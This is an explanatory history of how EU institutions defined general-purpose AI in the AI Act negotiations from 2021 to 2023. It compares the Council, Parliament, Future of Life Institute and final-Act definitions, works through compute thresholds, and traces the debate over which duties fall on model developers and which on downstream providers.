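# Defining "general-purpose AI system" in the EU AI Act negotiations

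## Why the AI Act needed a definition of general-purpose AI

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It works much like EU law on machinery, toys or medical devices. Before selling a risky product, a company must show that the product meets certain requirements and put the CE mark on it. How risky an AI product is depends mostly on what it is for.

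Some AI systems have no single fixed purpose. A large language model, a program that has learnt from vast amounts of text to continue or answer whatever text it receives, can translate a letter, summarise a contract or rank job applicants. The Commission's proposal had no category for such systems, which later drafts, from 2021 to 2023, called "general-purpose AI systems". From late 2021 until December 2023, the EU's institutions argued over whether the law should cover them, how to define them, and who should be responsible for them.

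### Risk follows from intended purpose

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) sorts AI by use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. It sets light disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes, and heavy duties for high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside check under EU safety law, or if its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive areas that includes hiring, credit scoring, education and policing.

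The scheme depends on two definitions. The "provider" is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, to put it on the market or into service under its own name, for money or for free. The "intended purpose" is the use the provider intends for the system, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider's own documents therefore largely determine the system's risk class. Boine and Rolnick (2023) set out to trace the earlier history of intended purpose in EU law in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*. Their subtitle, "trying to fit a square peg into a round hole", reflects their view that the concept suits general-purpose AI poorly.

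The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk-management process, examine the training data for gaps and bias, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must then assess whether the system meets these requirements before selling it. Nearly every step depends on the system's intended purpose. Article 9 of the European Commission's proposal requires testing to show that the system performs consistently for that purpose, and Article 10 requires the data to suit the specific setting in which people will use the system. It is hard to see what a provider would test a system against if it had no stated purpose.

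### One model, one CV-screening tool

Suppose a developer trains a language model and sells access to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive answers. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 this way since 2020. A software firm writes instructions for the model, perhaps fine-tunes it (trains it further on its own examples), and sells the result to employers as a tool that ranks CVs. This raises the question of which company is the provider, and of what.

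The tool is easy to classify. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI* (2021) quotes the recruitment entry in Annex III, which includes "screening or filtering applications". The European Commission said in a recital, one of the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, that it considered such systems high-risk because they can affect people's careers and livelihoods and can perpetuate discrimination against women, certain age groups or people with disabilities. The software firm is therefore the provider of a high-risk system and has the full set of duties.

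The developer is also a provider, but of the model, and the model's documentation doesn't mention hiring. On the most natural reading, the model is not high-risk and its developer has almost no obligations. The software firm must examine the training data for bias, but it has no access to most of that data, and only the developer knows what text the model was trained on. Under Recital 60 of the proposal, suppliers of "pre-trained models" were to cooperate with providers "as appropriate", but a recital does not itself create a legal duty.

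Under Article 28, a third party took over the provider's duties if it sold a high-risk system under its own name, changed the system's intended purpose, or modified it substantially. In the last two cases, the original provider no longer had those duties. Mozilla (2022) took this to mean that anyone who adapts a general-purpose system to a specific purpose, or fine-tunes a model, would take on all of the provider's responsibilities. The article's text is a little narrower, because it covers only systems that were already high-risk, and the language model was not. The software firm would still take on the provider's duties for the CV tool, because it sells a high-risk system under its own name.

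Companies that supplied such models had the opposite worry. *Joint Letter on AI Proposal* (2021), published that October by the Polish employers' association ZPP, complained that the main burden would fall on providers, including those who offer general-purpose APIs or open-source models that others later put to high-risk uses. Its example was an open deepfake-detection API adopted by police forces. The API's supplier would often have neither the knowledge nor the means to comply. The proposal's text left a gap that allowed two readings. Mozilla read it as placing the whole burden on the firm that adapts a model, while the letter's signatories feared that the burden would reach the firm that supplied it.

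The gap widens if the employer skips the software firm and pastes CVs straight into a general chatbot. In that case, nobody has sold a hiring tool, and the employer is only a "user" in the proposal's terms. Article 28 does not clearly cover the employer, since the chatbot was never high-risk.

### The institutions and the timetable

The Commission proposes EU laws of this kind. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, made up of the member states' ministers, each amend the proposal and must agree on one text. The Council's presidency rotates among the member states every six months, and the country that holds it drafts compromise texts for the others to discuss. Once the member states agree on a negotiating position, they adopt it as their "general approach". Parliament, Council and Commission then work out a common text in closed negotiations called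 the trilogue.

The presidency mattered a great deal for general-purpose AI, because Slovenia, France and the Czech Republic each gave a different answer during their six months. The dates of the general approach, the plenary vote and the first trilogues come from a briefing for member states' ambassadors, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). (Council documents keep the title of the proposal they discuss, so several papers in this history share one name.)

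| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 29 November 2021 | The Slovenian presidency's text exempts general-purpose AI systems |
| 13 May 2022 | The French presidency's text brings them under the Act |
| 30 November 2022 | *OpenAI releases ChatGPT* |
| 6 December 2022 | Under the Czech presidency, the Council unanimously adopts its general approach |
| 11 May 2023 | Parliament's lead committees vote on their position |
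| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's plenary adopts it by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions; the first trilogue follows the same day |
| July to December 2023 | Further trilogues, ending in a political agreement on 9 December |
| 2024 | Parliament (13 March) and Council (21 May) adopt the Act; it enters into force on 1 August |

The Council had already been drafting rules for general-purpose AI for a year when ChatGPT came out, with image recognition and translation services in mind as much as chatbots. ChatGPT was released a year and a day after the Slovenian text and six days before the Council fixed its position. Parliament, however, settled its position in the months when ChatGPT was the main news in the field.

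Training compute, a measure that entered the negotiations late, is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a language model, the usual estimate is 6 × parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) × training tokens (the word fragments it learns from). GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP by this estimate.

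### The Slovenian exemption

The first decision was whether to cover general-purpose AI at all, and Slovenia's presidency was against it. The presidency had spent the autumn of 2021 going through the proposal with the other governments, 18 of which sent written comments. A progress report of 22 November, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), records that several member states worried that providers would carry most of the obligations, although AI reaches the market through chains of companies whose roles are hard to separate. These states thought the division of responsibilities might need to be reconsidered.

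A week later the presidency circulated its compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It contained a new Article 52a with four short paragraphs:

1. Placing a general-purpose AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it does not, on its own, bring the system under the Act.
2. Anyone who sells such a system under their own name, or uses it, for a purpose that the Act regulates becomes the provider.
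3. The same goes for anyone who builds it into a regulated AI system, whether or not they modify it.
4. None of this depends on whether the general-purpose system is open source.

For the CV tool, this means that the model's developer has no obligations under the Act. The software firm is the provider of the screening tool under paragraph 3, even if it never changed the model itself. The employer who pastes CVs into a chatbot also becomes a provider, under paragraph 2, and would have to document and assess a system it only subscribes to. The Commission had written these duties mainly for companies that develop or sell AI systems.

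The reasoning appeared in a new recital, 70a, which said that general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Without an intended purpose, none of the high-risk rules could apply. The recital also contained the only description of a general-purpose system, a list of functions such as speech recognition and translation. It repeated the call for suppliers to cooperate with firms that build on their systems. The Council of the European Union's draft left that call out of Article 52a, so a firm building on a system could ask its developer for information but had no right to it under that article.

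There is a respectable case for the rule. The presidency argued in the Council of the European Union's progress report that when another company builds a general-purpose system into its product, the original supplier may have little or no influence over whether that product complies. ZPP made the same complaint in its letter. In *Proposed EU AI Act—Presidency compromise text*, Kazim, Güçlütürk and colleagues (2022) welcomed the exemption for a related reason, that nobody can assess the risk of harm to people without considering the use case. They misread the draft's abbreviation "AIA" as "algorithm impact assessment" rather than the Act itself, but their point applies equally to the risk management that Article 9 requires. The rule was also clear, unlike the Commission's text.

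The argument from control justifies only some of the duties that Article 52a gave the software firm. The firm knows its customers, so it can write instructions for recruiters and decide when a person must review a ranking. But it cannot examine or repair training data that it has never seen.

Most of Kazim and colleagues' comment consists of objections. They wrote that almost every controversial AI system is built on a general-purpose system, so the main risk is connected to these systems. They suggested that regulators should monitor general-purpose systems throughout their life, and that regulating them might even be more efficient than regulating each product, since many products derive from a few systems. That seems right for the hiring example. If the language model marks down CVs with gaps for childcare, every screening tool built on it may inherit the flaw, and each software firm would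 have to find it separately.

They also doubted that anyone could tell what the exemption covered. The draft's articles did not define general-purpose AI, and recital 70a listed video generation as a general function. A deepfake generator might therefore be exempt as "general purpose", though in their view it is not. It was also unclear why the exemption extended to the Act's banned practices. Unlike the high-risk list, the list of bans does not depend on intended use, so having no intended purpose should make no difference. Yet Article 52a(1) exempted general-purpose systems from the whole regulation.

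Malgieri and Tiani (2021) responded to the Slovenian text within a week, in *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*. They granted that the change could bring clarity and lighter burdens for developers, but warned that it could lead to "protection gaps and fewer design duties". They also pointed out that many of the exempt systems come from big technology companies.

### The French reversal

France took over the presidency in January 2022. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, reported in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) that by May several member states had sent suggestions on Article 52a, which the French were reviewing. It also reported that committees in Parliament were by then proposing amendments or approaches of their own.

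On 13 May the presidency replaced the article containing the exemption with three new articles that gave providers of general-purpose systems some duties. In its note to the other governments, the Council of the European Union's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), the presidency said it wanted to better balance obligations between these providers and those who use their systems to make high-risk ones, and to divide responsibility fairly along the whole chain.

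The note names no critic, so any account of who persuaded the French is partly guesswork. Kazim and colleagues published in June and Mozilla wrote its brief in November, both too late to have prompted the change. The stated reason matches points several governments had already raised in November 2021, and the member states' comments on Article 52a seem the most probable cause.

Neither the Council's general approach nor Parliament's position returned to a blanket exemption, although in late 2023 some governments fought hard over how strict the rules for the most powerful models should be. The French draft also made clear, in its Article 4a, that the prohibitions and the transparency duties applied to general-purpose systems as they did to any others. The Council's new text moved the description of a general-purpose system from the recitals to the Act's binding definitions in Article 3. Companies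 would now have duties because their product fell within the category, so they needed to know which products it covered.

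## Where to draw the line: the rival definitions

The Council of the European Union settled on its definition in its general approach of December 2022. Article 3(1b) defines a general-purpose AI system as one that its provider intends to perform "generally applicable functions". The functions it lists include translation, answering questions, detecting patterns, recognising images or speech, and generating video or audio. A general-purpose system may be used in many contexts and integrated into many other systems. The definition applies however the provider releases the system, including as open source.

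The Slovenian draft had described systems "able to perform" these functions, but the words "intended by the provider" changed the test from what a system can do to what its provider intends. An intent test is an awkward fit for a category that exists because these systems have no intended purpose. The two ideas are only just compatible, because the Council's text defines an intended purpose as a use, including "the specific context and conditions of use", and a function has no context. For example, a provider can intend a system to translate without intending it for asylum interviews. But the test gives weight to the provider's own account of its product, and it leaves out abilities the provider did not foresee, which large language models are the most likely systems to have.

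The phrase "generally applicable functions" is the bigger problem, because almost any machine-learning system detects patterns. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, thought the wording might even cover linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data. Recital 6a of the general approach makes this reading more plausible, since it lists logistic regression, a close relative, among machine-learning techniques. The phrase about many contexts doesn't narrow the category either, because it only describes what such a system "may" do. Recital 12c does require the provider to intend use "in a plurality of contexts", but the binding article has no such condition.

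In a 2022 survey by Andreas Liebl and Till Klein, 45% of EU start-ups said their systems were general-purpose under the draft definition, and another 13% were not sure. Uuk and colleagues, who cite these figures, don't say how many firms took part or how the surveyors chose them. The answers are also the firms' own legal guesses, so the survey doesn't show whether the definition covered nearly half of them or many of them misread it. Either would be a bad sign for a category meant to single out unusually versatile systems.

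### Tasks instead of functions

The Future of Life Institute at first worked with the Council's list. A proposal from the Institute, quoted in *General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems (GPAIS)* (Triguero, Molina and colleagues, 2023), repeats the list's functions almost word for word and adds "multiple intended and unintended purposes". In 2022 Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez of the Institute and four co-authors dropped the list and defined a general-purpose system as one that can do a variety of distinct tasks, as it stands or after adaptation, including some for which it was "not intentionally and specifically trained".

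They considered four ways in which a system can be general:

- **Ability** is a broad category of action, such as language or vision.
- **Domain** is the part of the economy in which people use the system, such as health care or education.
- **Task** is a specific problem or goal, such as summarising a text.
- **Output** is what the system produces, such as an essay, a picture or a move in a game.

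A system can be general in one way and narrow in another. An image classifier, which sorts pictures into fixed categories, has one ability and performs one task, but it is general in domain because hospitals, farms and car makers can all use it. The "functions" in the Council's definition look most like abilities, so a system with a single ability could qualify as general-purpose.

*The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems* explains that the group chose "task" partly because it is a standard unit in machine-learning research. Researchers can compare two systems on the same task even if their outputs look different. The definition covers GPT-3, which its developer trained to predict the next word and people then adapted to translate and write code. It doesn't cover a voice assistant that does ten things because its maker bundled ten single-task models together.

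It is hard to decide what a developer trained a system *for*. Predicting the next word across a huge body of text gives a model some practice at almost everything people write about. Developers also deliberately train models on long lists of tasks, and each task they add no longer counts as one the model can do without training. Taken literally, the definition therefore makes a system look less general the more broadly its developer trains it. The word "some" avoids this problem in most real cases, since a capable language model will always do something that nobody planned. But a regulator would need to know a good deal about the training data to prove that.

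Campos and Laurent (2023) edited the definition further, removing "be adapted to" and "intentionally" and requiring the tasks to be "valuable". Triguero and colleagues report that Campos and Laurent worried that including adaptability would make the definition cover too many systems. Their example was BERT, an early language model that poses little risk and can't easily do anything else once it has been fine-tuned to translate. Triguero and colleagues objected that a definition limited to the riskiest models would be of little help to research, which is a fair complaint from researchers but a much weaker objection to a safety law.

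### Purposes, data, scores and counts

Uuk and colleagues collected several proposals that started from other properties. Gahntz and Pershan, writing for Mozilla in 2022, defined general-purpose systems as those that come "without a specific intended purpose" and can serve many purposes, including some that the original provider never foresaw or declared. This definition keeps the language of purpose and fits the structure of the Act well, but a provider might escape the category by declaring a purpose. Engler and Renda (2022) focused on how developers train these systems on "especially large datasets" to perform many tasks, which makes them easy to adapt to narrower ones. They gave no figure for "especially large", and any figure would soon have been out of date.

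Moës (2022) proposed defining general-purpose AI systems by measurement. The preferred definition covered systems that scored above x% on a standard EU test of generality, run by a European Benchmarking Institute. A temporary definition covered systems that could reasonably be foreseen to carry out a broad range of tasks, for example ten or more, from an official EU list without substantial modification. Moës left x blank, and the EU had no official list. Still, a company could have applied either definition without arguing over the meaning of "general", which was not true of the other proposals.

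Uuk and colleagues then asked how a regulator might decide whether a system can do many distinct tasks. They examined four tests.

*Quantity* means counting tasks, as Moës suggested. The count depends on who writes the list. O\*NET, an American database of occupations, has about 19,500 task statements but only about 300 "intermediate work activities". On the longer list, "recommending" an economic policy and "advising" on one are separate tasks, so a system would reach a threshold of ten more easily. Someone would also have to keep the list current, and developers might design products to stay just below the threshold.

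*Performance* adds the condition that the system does the tasks well. Simple autocomplete software can in theory finish a complex report, but the report will be bad. Regulators would need to choose benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) and set a pass mark for each. Developers could then understate what their systems can do.

*Adaptability* is how easily a system picks up a new task, perhaps from a few examples or none. A definition based on it would cover products that look narrow. For example, the fantasy role-playing game AI Dungeon ran on a customised version of GPT-3, and players found prompts that brought out the model's other abilities. But some systems without a fixed purpose don't learn tasks in this way, so a regulator using this definition would miss them.

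*Emergence* refers to abilities that appear only when a model becomes large enough. A model with 100 billion parameters may do tasks that a similar model with one billion can't. Nobody can reliably predict these abilities, and the evidence for them came mostly from language models. A model without observed emergent abilities may still be general-purpose.

Uuk and colleagues proposed that a system should count as general-purpose if it passed an agreed threshold on any one of the four tests, though they also said the tests work best together. They did not set the thresholds. Requiring only one test would have made the category broad again, because a system wrongly included by that test would stay included however narrow it looked on the other three.

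### Parliament's two terms

Parliament used two definitions where the Council had one. Fieldfisher, a law firm, quotes both from the committees' text of May 2023. A "foundation model" is an AI model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A "general purpose AI system" is one that people can adapt and use in many applications "for which it was not intentionally and specifically designed". Under a recital, both general-purpose and specific-purpose systems could be implementations of a foundation model. For example, GPT-3 would be a foundation model, and a general chatbot or a CV-screening tool could be built on it.

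The first definition closely follows the one Stanford researchers gave when they introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021. As Triguero and colleagues quote it, the original described a model trained on broad data, "generally using self-supervision at scale", that can be adapted to many downstream tasks. In self-supervision, a model learns from raw data without people labelling the examples, for instance by predicting hidden words. Parliament left out self-supervision and added the condition about design. Its recitals also excluded narrower pre-trained models, including "simple multi-purpose AI systems".

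The second definition resembles the Institute's. It has "not intentionally and specifically designed" where the Institute's has "not intentionally and specifically trained", and that pair of adverbs is unusual enough to make coincidence unlikely. The dates also fit, since the Institute's version appeared in 2022. Its drafters later noted the resemblance but did not claim to have supplied the text. The wording probably reached Parliament from the Institute, directly or through someone else's amendment.

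That would be influence over a phrase, which is less than influence over what the rule covers. Parliament replaced "tasks" with "applications" and "trained" with "designed". The Institute had chosen "tasks" carefully, and an application can be a product or a sector as easily as a task. An image classifier designed for no particular industry arguably has a wide range of applications it wasn't specifically designed for. On that reading, Parliament's definition included some of the systems that the Institute had tried to exclude.

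### The final wording

The final Act puts the model first. Article 3(63), which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote in full, has these elements:

- The model "displays significant generality".
- It can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks".
- Others can integrate it into a variety of downstream systems or applications.
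- The way in which the provider markets it makes no difference.
- Models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market are outside the definition.

The definition also mentions training on large amounts of data with self-supervision, but the word "including" makes this an example rather than a condition. It no longer mentions the provider's intent or tasks for which the system was not trained. "Distinct tasks" was the Institute's phrase. The word "competently" adds a performance test, but the definition sets no benchmark or pass mark.

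Article 3(66) then defines a general-purpose AI system as one based on such a model that can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or inside other AI systems. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024) gives GPT-4 as an example of the model and ChatGPT as an example of the system. The CV-screening tool is normally an ordinary AI system with a general-purpose model inside, not a general-purpose system itself. The paper also notes that the Act sometimes refers to what a system is capable of and sometimes to the objectives its provider has set. A hiring tool that will also write poems if asked could be classified differently under the two approaches.

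The Act never defines "AI model" itself. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of systems and 43 of models. They suggest that a model should mean the trained parameters and the architecture, and a system should mean the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. This proposal would settle most ordinary cases, but it is not law.

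### Five test cases

The table applies each wording to five systems. The translation system and the image classifier are trained for one task each, and the regression tool fits trends to whatever figures a customer supplies. The results in the table are interpretations of the texts, not official rulings.

| System | Council, 2022 | Institute, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
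| Linear regression tool | Possibly, as "pattern detection" | No | Arguable as a system; not a foundation model | No |
| Image classifier | Yes, image recognition is listed | No | Arguable as a system; not a foundation model | No |
| Translation-only system | Yes, translation is listed | No | Arguable as a system; not a foundation model | No |
| Voice assistant made of single-task models | Yes, speech recognition is listed | No | Arguable as a system; not a foundation model | No |
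| GPT-3 | Yes | Yes | Foundation model | General-purpose AI model |

All four wordings cover GPT-3, so the dispute was mostly about the other systems in the table. The Council's text is the widest because a system needs only one listed function to qualify. The "arguable" entries for Parliament's text all depend on what "applications" means. The first four systems may qualify if it means sectors or products, but probably don't if it means tasks. Under the final Act, none of the voice assistant's component models is general-purpose, so the assistant isn't a general-purpose system either, because such a system must be based on a general-purpose model.

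How a product is built can matter more than how it looks. If a company restricts GPT-3 to translation, customers may see no difference between the result and the translation-only system in the table. But under the final Act, the product is built on a general-purpose model, and that model's developer has duties that the maker of a single-task model doesn't have.

### From tasks to training compute

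"Significant generality" is still a matter of judgement. Recital 98 of the Act indicates that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, should count as general. The European Commission made this more specific in its guidelines of 18 July 2025, under which a model is presumptively general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

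The European Commission considered it infeasible to list the tasks that a model must be able to perform, which ruled out Moës's count. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran reports that the consultation draft called benchmarks "too immature" to classify models reliably, although the final guidelines leave open their use in future. Compute has the practical advantage that a developer can estimate it from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

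GPT-3 passes easily: its roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP is about three times the threshold, and it generates text. For a smaller language model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens gives a less comfortable result:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP

This model falls just short of the threshold, although it has seven times the parameter count given in Recital 98 and was trained on more than six times as much data as GPT-3. Training it on about 2.4 trillion tokens would have put it over the threshold. The guidelines also allow a 30% margin of error in compute estimates, so a provider could properly report 8.4 × 10²² for a model whose true figure was slightly above 10²³.

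The Commission's examples show the same mismatch. One language model has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold because its training used 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but is above the threshold because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, using 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Recital 98 alone would probably lead to the opposite classification for both.

The consultation draft had set the threshold at 10²², and the 7-billion-parameter model would have been well above it. The Commission raised the threshold after deciding that several small models in its earlier comparison were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. That is a reasonable ground for leaving those models out of the sample, but it has little to do with how general a model of that size is.

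The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the criterion as "not an absolute rule". A model below the threshold is still general-purpose if it displays significant generality and competently performs a wide range of tasks, so the 7-billion-parameter model may be covered. A model above the threshold is not general-purpose if its abilities are narrow. The guidelines give nine examples of models outside the definition, and six of them meet the compute and output criterion. One is a speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold, which the Commission excludes because transcribing speech is all it can do competently. The criterion cannot determine whether such models are general-purpose, so a provider has to go back to counting distinct tasks, for which the Act has no list.

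## Which duties to impose, and on whom

The French presidency was the first to attach duties to general-purpose systems, and it took them from the rules for high-risk systems. Article 4b of the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022) applied most of the high-risk requirements, from risk management to cybersecurity, directly to any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as part of one. It left out logging and human oversight, which are hard to design without knowing the finished product. Providers could assess their own compliance without an outside body.

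General-purpose systems lacked the intended purpose that the high-risk rules referred to, so Article 4b(6) required providers to substitute the system's possible high-risk uses. This gave the developer of a language model something to test against, but the list of uses was very long. The maker of a CV-screening tool has to find out whether the tool ranks applicants fairly. The developer of GPT-3 would have had to do the same, and then answer similar questions about credit scoring, exam marking and every other entry in Annex III that involves text.

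In the hiring example, both companies now had duties. The software firm was still the provider of the screening tool, and the developer had to give the firm the information it needed to comply, with some protection for trade secrets. The Slovenian text had mentioned such cooperation only in a recital. The French text, however, exempted micro, small and medium-sized firms (in EU law, those with fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets) from the whole of Article 4b, including the duty to cooperate. A laboratory of that size can supply a model to thousands of products, and a software firm that chose such a supplier would have had no right to the information.

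### The Czech postponement

The Czech presidency stopped the requirements from applying directly. Under the Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2022), the Commission would carry out an impact assessment before adopting an implementing act, a detailed rule setting out how the requirements applied to general-purpose systems. The Council's *Fourth Presidency compromise text* (2022) added fines, which the previous draft had omitted, for providers who broke these rules.

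The Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022) gave the Commission 18 months from the Act's entry into force to adopt an implementing act. The requirements had grown to include the whole chapter on high-risk systems, with logging and human oversight, but the implementing act could adapt any of them, and none would apply until the implementing act did. The deadline bound only the Commission, so a late implementing act would have given developers longer without these requirements. Member states' ambassadors explained in the cover note that using an implementing act let governments "keep the final say".

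There was a reasonable technical case for waiting, since there were no agreed standards in 2022 for testing a general-purpose model, but waiting created uncertainty. BusinessEurope (2022), a federation of national business associations, complained that investors would be left waiting for a different implementing act in the same text, which would clarify which Annex III systems are high-risk. The complaint applies at least as well to the implementing act on general-purpose AI.

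Developers had one immediate duty, which was to cooperate with companies that built high-risk systems on theirs and to give them the necessary information. The Commission could later specify which information this covered. The exemption for smaller firms stayed, with a new condition to stop large companies from using small partner firms to get round the rules.

### Opting out by excluding high-risk uses

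Both the French and the Czech texts contained a way out. Under Article 4c, a provider that explicitly excluded high-risk uses in its instructions or accompanying information had no duties under Article 4b. There were two safeguards:

- The provider had to make the exclusion in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused".
- A provider that detected misuse, or heard of it, had to take all necessary and proportionate measures to prevent more.

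The Czechs tightened the second safeguard, which in the French version applied only to "statistically significant trends" of misuse. The general approach also required providers to exclude "all" high-risk uses where the French had written "any", so a provider could no longer argue that excluding one was enough.

In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a white paper that discussed this clause. It believed it qualified for the exemption but objected to the first safeguard, because a provider that studied how people might misuse its model would acquire "sufficient reasons" and lose the exemption, while one that never studied misuse would keep it. OpenAI proposed to exempt providers that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable measures against it.

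The objection is a good one. The safeguard, read literally, abolishes the exemption, because every developer of a language model knows that somebody may misuse it. A narrower reading keeps the exemption but gives developers an incentive to avoid learning about misuse. OpenAI's wording would have removed that incentive, but it would also have exempted a company from the high-risk requirements in return for precautions the company largely designed itself.

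OpenAI's belief that it already qualified is less convincing. It told officials that it would not support using GPT-3 to determine eligibility for employment, but said only that it "generally disallows most" high-risk uses. The general approach, adopted three months later, required a provider to exclude all of them.

Suppose a developer forbids using its model for hiring and the software firm sells its CV tool anyway. If the model runs behind an API, the developer may notice the misuse or learn of it from a rejected applicant's complaint, and can then close the firm's account. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, it can't see the tool or switch it off. Article 4c didn't require the developer to look for misuse in either case.

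A valid exclusion also removed the duty to help downstream providers, since that duty was part of Article 4b. A software firm had to either give up its product or ignore the ban and take on all the duties of a high-risk provider, with no right to help from the company that knew the training data. The safeguards dealt with bad faith and misuse that came to light, but left most of this gap open.

### Whether the risk lies in the use or the model

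Industry groups opposed any such duties for developers. In September 2022, ten trade associations, including the software group BSA (2022), asked the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act. Two months later, BusinessEurope wrote that regulating it broadly "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". On this view, risk arises from how a system is used, so whoever chooses a high-risk use should be responsible for it. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME article based partly on documents released by the Commission, reports that Microsoft and Google had argued much the same. BusinessEurope also feared that Europe would lose access to products that use general-purpose AI in high-risk areas. The exclusion clause made that more likely because it gave developers a reason to forbid such products.

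The Future of Life Institute (2022) and nine other civil-society groups replied in an open letter that October. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) quotes their central demand, that developers and users share responsibility "according to their level of control, resources and capabilities". The signatories noted that only a handful of very well-resourced companies provided these systems. Some businesses agreed. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* called for balanced duties along the supply chain, because many small technology firms depend on AI services from a few large suppliers. Companies' positions seem to have depended largely on whether they sold models or bought them.

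In April 2023, researchers led by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, disputed the industry's premise. Their paper, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (2023), gives examples of harms that a model passes on to every product built on it, such as hate speech and the reproduction of phone numbers or medical documents from its training data. They wrote that such harms can "only be addressed in the GPAI model itself". They compared the exclusion clause to online privacy notices, which rarely inform anyone. According to the institute, more than 50 people and organisations signed the paper.

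The researchers' claim goes somewhat too far, because the software firm can remove names and addresses from CVs before the model processes them and test whether its tool ranks women lower. The industry's argument has the same weakness as the Slovenian exemption, since the company that chooses the use cannot fix the training data. These points suggest dividing the duties, so that the developer checks the data and the software firm tests the tool on real job applications.

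### Parliament regulates the model

The European Parliament came close to that division in June 2023. Its Article 28b put duties on the provider of a foundation model before the model reached the market, whatever anyone planned to use it for. The provider had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks it could not remove;
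- use only training data that it had examined for suitability and possible bias;
- test the model throughout development, with independent experts, for qualities such as performance, predictability and cybersecurity;
- reduce energy use and make it measurable;
- write documentation and instructions that would enable downstream providers to comply with the Act;
- run a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

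Providers of models used in generative AI also had to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI system, build in safeguards against unlawful content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in the training data. A company that specialised someone else's model into a generative system had these three duties too.

The move from systems to models changed who was responsible. In the Council's text, a developer's duties depended on whether its system might have a high-risk use, so the developer could avoid them by ruling such uses out. Article 28b imposed duties on the developer of any foundation model, even if the developer ruled out high-risk uses. The software firm that built the CV tool on the model had separate duties as the tool's provider and did not take over the developer's. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative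 AI* (2023) points out that companies using a foundation model were outside Article 28b but could still fall under the high-risk rules.

Parliament also tried to correct the imbalance between large suppliers and small customers. If a company built a foundation model directly into a high-risk system, the model's provider had to hand over technical documentation and give technical access or other help. A new Article 28a made unfair terms, such as one excluding liability for gross negligence, unenforceable when a supplier imposed them on a small firm.

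Because Article 28b did not name any uses to test against, some of its duties had no clear limit. A developer can check its data for bias without knowing what customers will build, but it is much harder to say when the developer has done enough to reduce foreseeable risks to democracy. The French text had the opposite problem, since it required tests against too many uses.

Perrigo judged that OpenAI's lobbying appeared to have succeeded. An early draft in Parliament would have made systems high-risk if they produced text that people could mistake for human writing. OpenAI had asked for this provision to be removed, and the adopted position did not contain it. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights. The documents don't establish that OpenAI's request caused the change. Parliament also gave OpenAI duties that no exclusion clause could remove. About 15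 industry associations evidently didn't regard Parliament's text as a victory, since in September 2023 they were still asking negotiators to let developers prohibit high-risk uses, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023).

### Open-source models

Article 28b expressly covered models released under free and open-source licences. Mozilla, the developer of the Firefox browser, had asked the EU to take account of the "special nature of open source" and to give each duty to whoever was best placed to meet it. An open-source developer may have no customers or revenue, and has little control over a model once people have downloaded it. But anyone can examine the model, so a downstream firm can get some of the information that the other drafts would have required by law.

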